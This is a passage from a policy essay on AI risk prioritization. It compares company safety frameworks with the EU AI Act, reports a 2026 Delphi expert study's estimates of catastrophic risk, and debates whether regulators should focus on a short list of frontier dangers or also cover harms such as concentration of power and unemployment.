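Alignment and control, the group closest to loss of control, had the highest average in this sample, but it was barely above the score for a mere mention. Company frameworks scored much higher than the law on technical dangers. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on both alignment and security, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scored zero. Franklin argues that the companies' strength on technical safety makes their coverage seem broader than it is, and that they leave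 out the risks they contribute to, such as market concentration.

One person did all the scoring, though Franklin published the scores and the excerpts behind them. The average also depends on which instruments are in the sample, because a voluntary text without enforcement cannot score 3. Some of the 29 "risks" are remedies, such as "macroprudential AI regulation", so a low score on one of these means that a particular policy is missing. Most of the sample consists of texts about AI, so an employment law that protected workers from mass redundancies would not have raised the economic score, even if it dealt with the harm well.

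### What the experts considered most severe

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasoning. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the same 24 risks as the MIT mapping.

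Each expert rated only the risks within their own expertise, by spreading 100 points across five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave two sets of estimates for the five years to late 2030, one assuming no additional safeguards and the other assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

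The table shows the average estimated chance of catastrophe for seven risks. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) are from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

| Risk in the study | Place on the short list | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Contributes to all four risks | 21.5% | 12% |
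| Weapons and cyberattacks | CBRN and cyber offence | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | None | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | A main cause of loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | None | 17% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | None | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information, spread unintentionally | None | 12.8% | 7% |

CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control all have close counterparts near the top. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts, whatever their field, to name their three main concerns, about 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, which was also the most common choice.

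Support for including manipulation is weaker. The closest category in the study, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns, was a main concern for 22% of the experts. It was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, but unintentional false information was. The EU's drafters, by contrast, limited their category to strategic distortion. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because the top five averages all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

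Concentration of power is the most striking omission from the list. It came second among the experts' main concerns, at 23.5%, and fourth for average severity. It was also one of five risks that still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic safeguards. Two of the other four (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) correspond to risks on the short list. The remaining two, environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", at 11%, are also missing from it.

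Safeguards reduced the experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points but their estimate for environmental harm by only five. The experts may have thought that known safeguards work better against the listed risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a higher estimate also has more room to fall. That cannot fully explain the gap, since the estimate for misalignment started at about the same level as that for environmental harm and fell by eight points. But the estimate for competition, an unlisted risk, fell by about ten, so the larger reductions were not confined to the listed risks.

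### How far to trust the estimates

The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 without new safeguards, and that all 24 had at least a 5% chance even with them. These estimates are high, and they came from specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who rated the risks they worked on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. The panel's ratings may therefore be more useful for comparing the risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

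Even the comparison has weaknesses. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. The 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 25% for concentration of power and 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks, so either could be the greater danger. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the figures can't be added together because the categories overlap.

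Another problem is that slow financial losses can meet the study's definition of catastrophe. PPC Land quotes a participant who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work because of AI. Their combined loss of $10 million would reach the study's middle level of harm. If two million such workers lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe. California's law would not count those losses, because they do not come from a single incident. The experts' estimate for unemployment may therefore be of a slow economic loss, while their estimate for weapons is of mass death. Someone who thinks mass death is far worse could accept all the estimates and still prefer the short list.

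### The case for a short list

A regulator cannot examine 24 risks with equal care. Saeri and colleagues cite guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that organisations must set priorities because their resources are limited. The EU's AI Office, for example, began enforcement with only 36 people in its evaluation unit. Regulators still need to justify their choice of priorities.

OpenAI's criteria include how severe the harm would be and whether it could be repaired. If a recruitment tool is found to be biased, a regulator can order changes and compensation for the applicants, whereas fixing safeguards after an engineered pandemic would be too late for the people it killed. This is a strong reason to treat CBRN weapons differently from most everyday harms, even if a catastrophe is much less likely.

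But some unlisted risks meet the same standard. For example, a small group that used AI to seize power could keep it for decades. The highest level of harm in the Delphi study includes "authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues suggest might be worse than the million deaths listed at the same level. Severity supports a list of priorities, but it does not explain why this one leaves out concentration of power.

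The chairs of the EU Code's safety working groups defended the list by arguing that the law should concentrate on dangers specific to frontier models. This focus has a practical advantage, because the same model may help a hacker, a weapon-maker and a fraudster, and its developer can add safeguards against all of them. Saeri and colleagues agree that action by businesses that use a model, or by their customers, would come too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms of this kind.

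They do not think the same approach would work for inequality or concentration of power. These problems depend on who owns the technology and who shares in the profits, so addressing them requires competition policy and worker protections. A developer's safety team can make a model refuse to write malware, but it can't decide how many people an insurance company will replace with that model. This is a good reason to leave unemployment out of a developer's tests and have other authorities deal with it, which a short list for developers does not prevent.

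The EU's drafters, OpenAI and Hugging Face all gave weight to whether a company can measure a risk. With a clear threshold, a company knows when it has to act and an outsider can check whether it has.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how heavily this argument relies on the tests. In older industries, regulators set limits on the risk itself. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year unacceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and use these as a substitute for the probability and severity of harm.

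Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds of this kind work poorly for risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance may not reveal those risks. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while others doubt that risk management can capture such harms. Developers therefore have a reason to begin with weapons and cyber offence, which are easier to test for. Difficulty of testing is a weaker reason to leave a harm off the list permanently, because companies will put less effort into developing tests that no rule requires.

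The Strategic Foresight Group makes a diplomatic case for a short list. The United States and China disagree about privacy, free speech and the proper role of the state, so a treaty that covered all of these would probably fail. But both countries would suffer if terrorists obtained a biological weapon or an AI system escaped human control. A narrow agreement on such dangers could also build the trust needed for a broader one.

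The weakness of this approach is that rivals agree most easily about dangers from which none of them gains. The experts rated competition between states among the highest risks, but each government hopes to win that competition. Some governments might also welcome AI that helps them watch or persuade their own citizens. Franklin makes a similar point about companies, which are unlikely to write binding rules against their own market power. Agreement among rivals is useful for choosing where to start negotiations, but it tends to exclude the harms that the negotiators cause.

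Finally, the EU's drafters argued that other laws would deal better with many of the harms they left out. Those laws cover some harms much better than others, and the dispute over fundamental rights exposed several gaps. Environmental harm seldom appears in AI documents, but governments already regulate the electricity, water and land that data centres need. Competition authorities can act if a developer abuses its market power, though they have no general mandate to stop a political leader from using AI to seize control of a state. Harm between AI agents is the hardest to cover. A financial regulator may be able to step in if trading agents cause a crash, but many other settings have no equivalent authority.

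### The case against it

CDT and its allies feared that a list of catastrophes would distract from harms people already suffer, such as discrimination. Franklin has the same concern about the economy and daily life, where the scores were lowest. An official who reads a company's detailed framework on bioweapons might conclude that the company has its risks under control, although the framework contains almost nothing about jobs.

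There is little evidence that the short list draws attention away from other harms. Privacy and transparency are among the most common subjects in the MIT mapping, and California passed laws on other uses of AI in the same year as SB 53. The neglected harms, such as concentration of power and multi-agent risk, are mostly ones that few lawmakers address anywhere, so the short list may have done little to cause that neglect, though it does nothing to correct it.

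Another objection is that any fixed list will miss new dangers. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a catalogue of risks can look more complete than it is when there is little evidence behind it. Past incidents are a limited guide, because databases record the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most probable or serious. Legislation also lags behind the technology. Franklin estimates that the EU AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to enforcement, while AI went from GPT-4 to widely used autonomous agents in about two.

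A longer list would not solve this. Franklin used 29 categories and still found that autonomous agents and international crisis coordination did not fit neatly into any. A defender of the short list can reasonably say that a company also needs a good method for finding new risks. The EU Code requires such a method, but most company frameworks lack one.

AI developers could borrow methods that engineers in other industries use to find hazards. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers go through a process step by step and ask what would happen if there were more of something than they intended, less of it, or none at all. If someone had applied this method to OpenAI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, the word "more" might have prompted them to ask what would happen if agents that were meant to work alone exchanged thousands of messages. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers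 designed such methods for simpler and more predictable systems. Even so, the methods would give a company a better chance of noticing a new danger than a list of four risks would.

The hardest objection to answer concerns slow harms that nobody has a clear duty to prevent. One example is the "risk creep" that can follow when companies compare a new model with those already available. If developers accept any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the best one on the market, then after ten releases the newest model could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started from. Ziosi and colleagues describe how risk can build up like this across an industry without anyone detecting it. Risk creep affects the listed risks too, and a longer list would not remove it unless developers also compared their models with a fixed starting point.

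For harms outside the list, it is often hard to decide who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts in the Delphi study gave a high share of responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave much less to users and the public, whom they considered the most vulnerable. But Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. The experts also disagreed about who should have some duties, including whether the companies that supply computing power should be responsible for multi-agent risks.

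A short list at least avoids this confusion for the four risks it names, because developers know they must assess them. Franklin suggests how governments might assign responsibility for some of the others. They could require companies to report large workforce changes caused by AI, much as banks report large exposures to a single borrower, and have a permanent public body monitor how concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure has become. A labour ministry would then see job losses building up across an economy, which no developer could have measured by testing its model before release.
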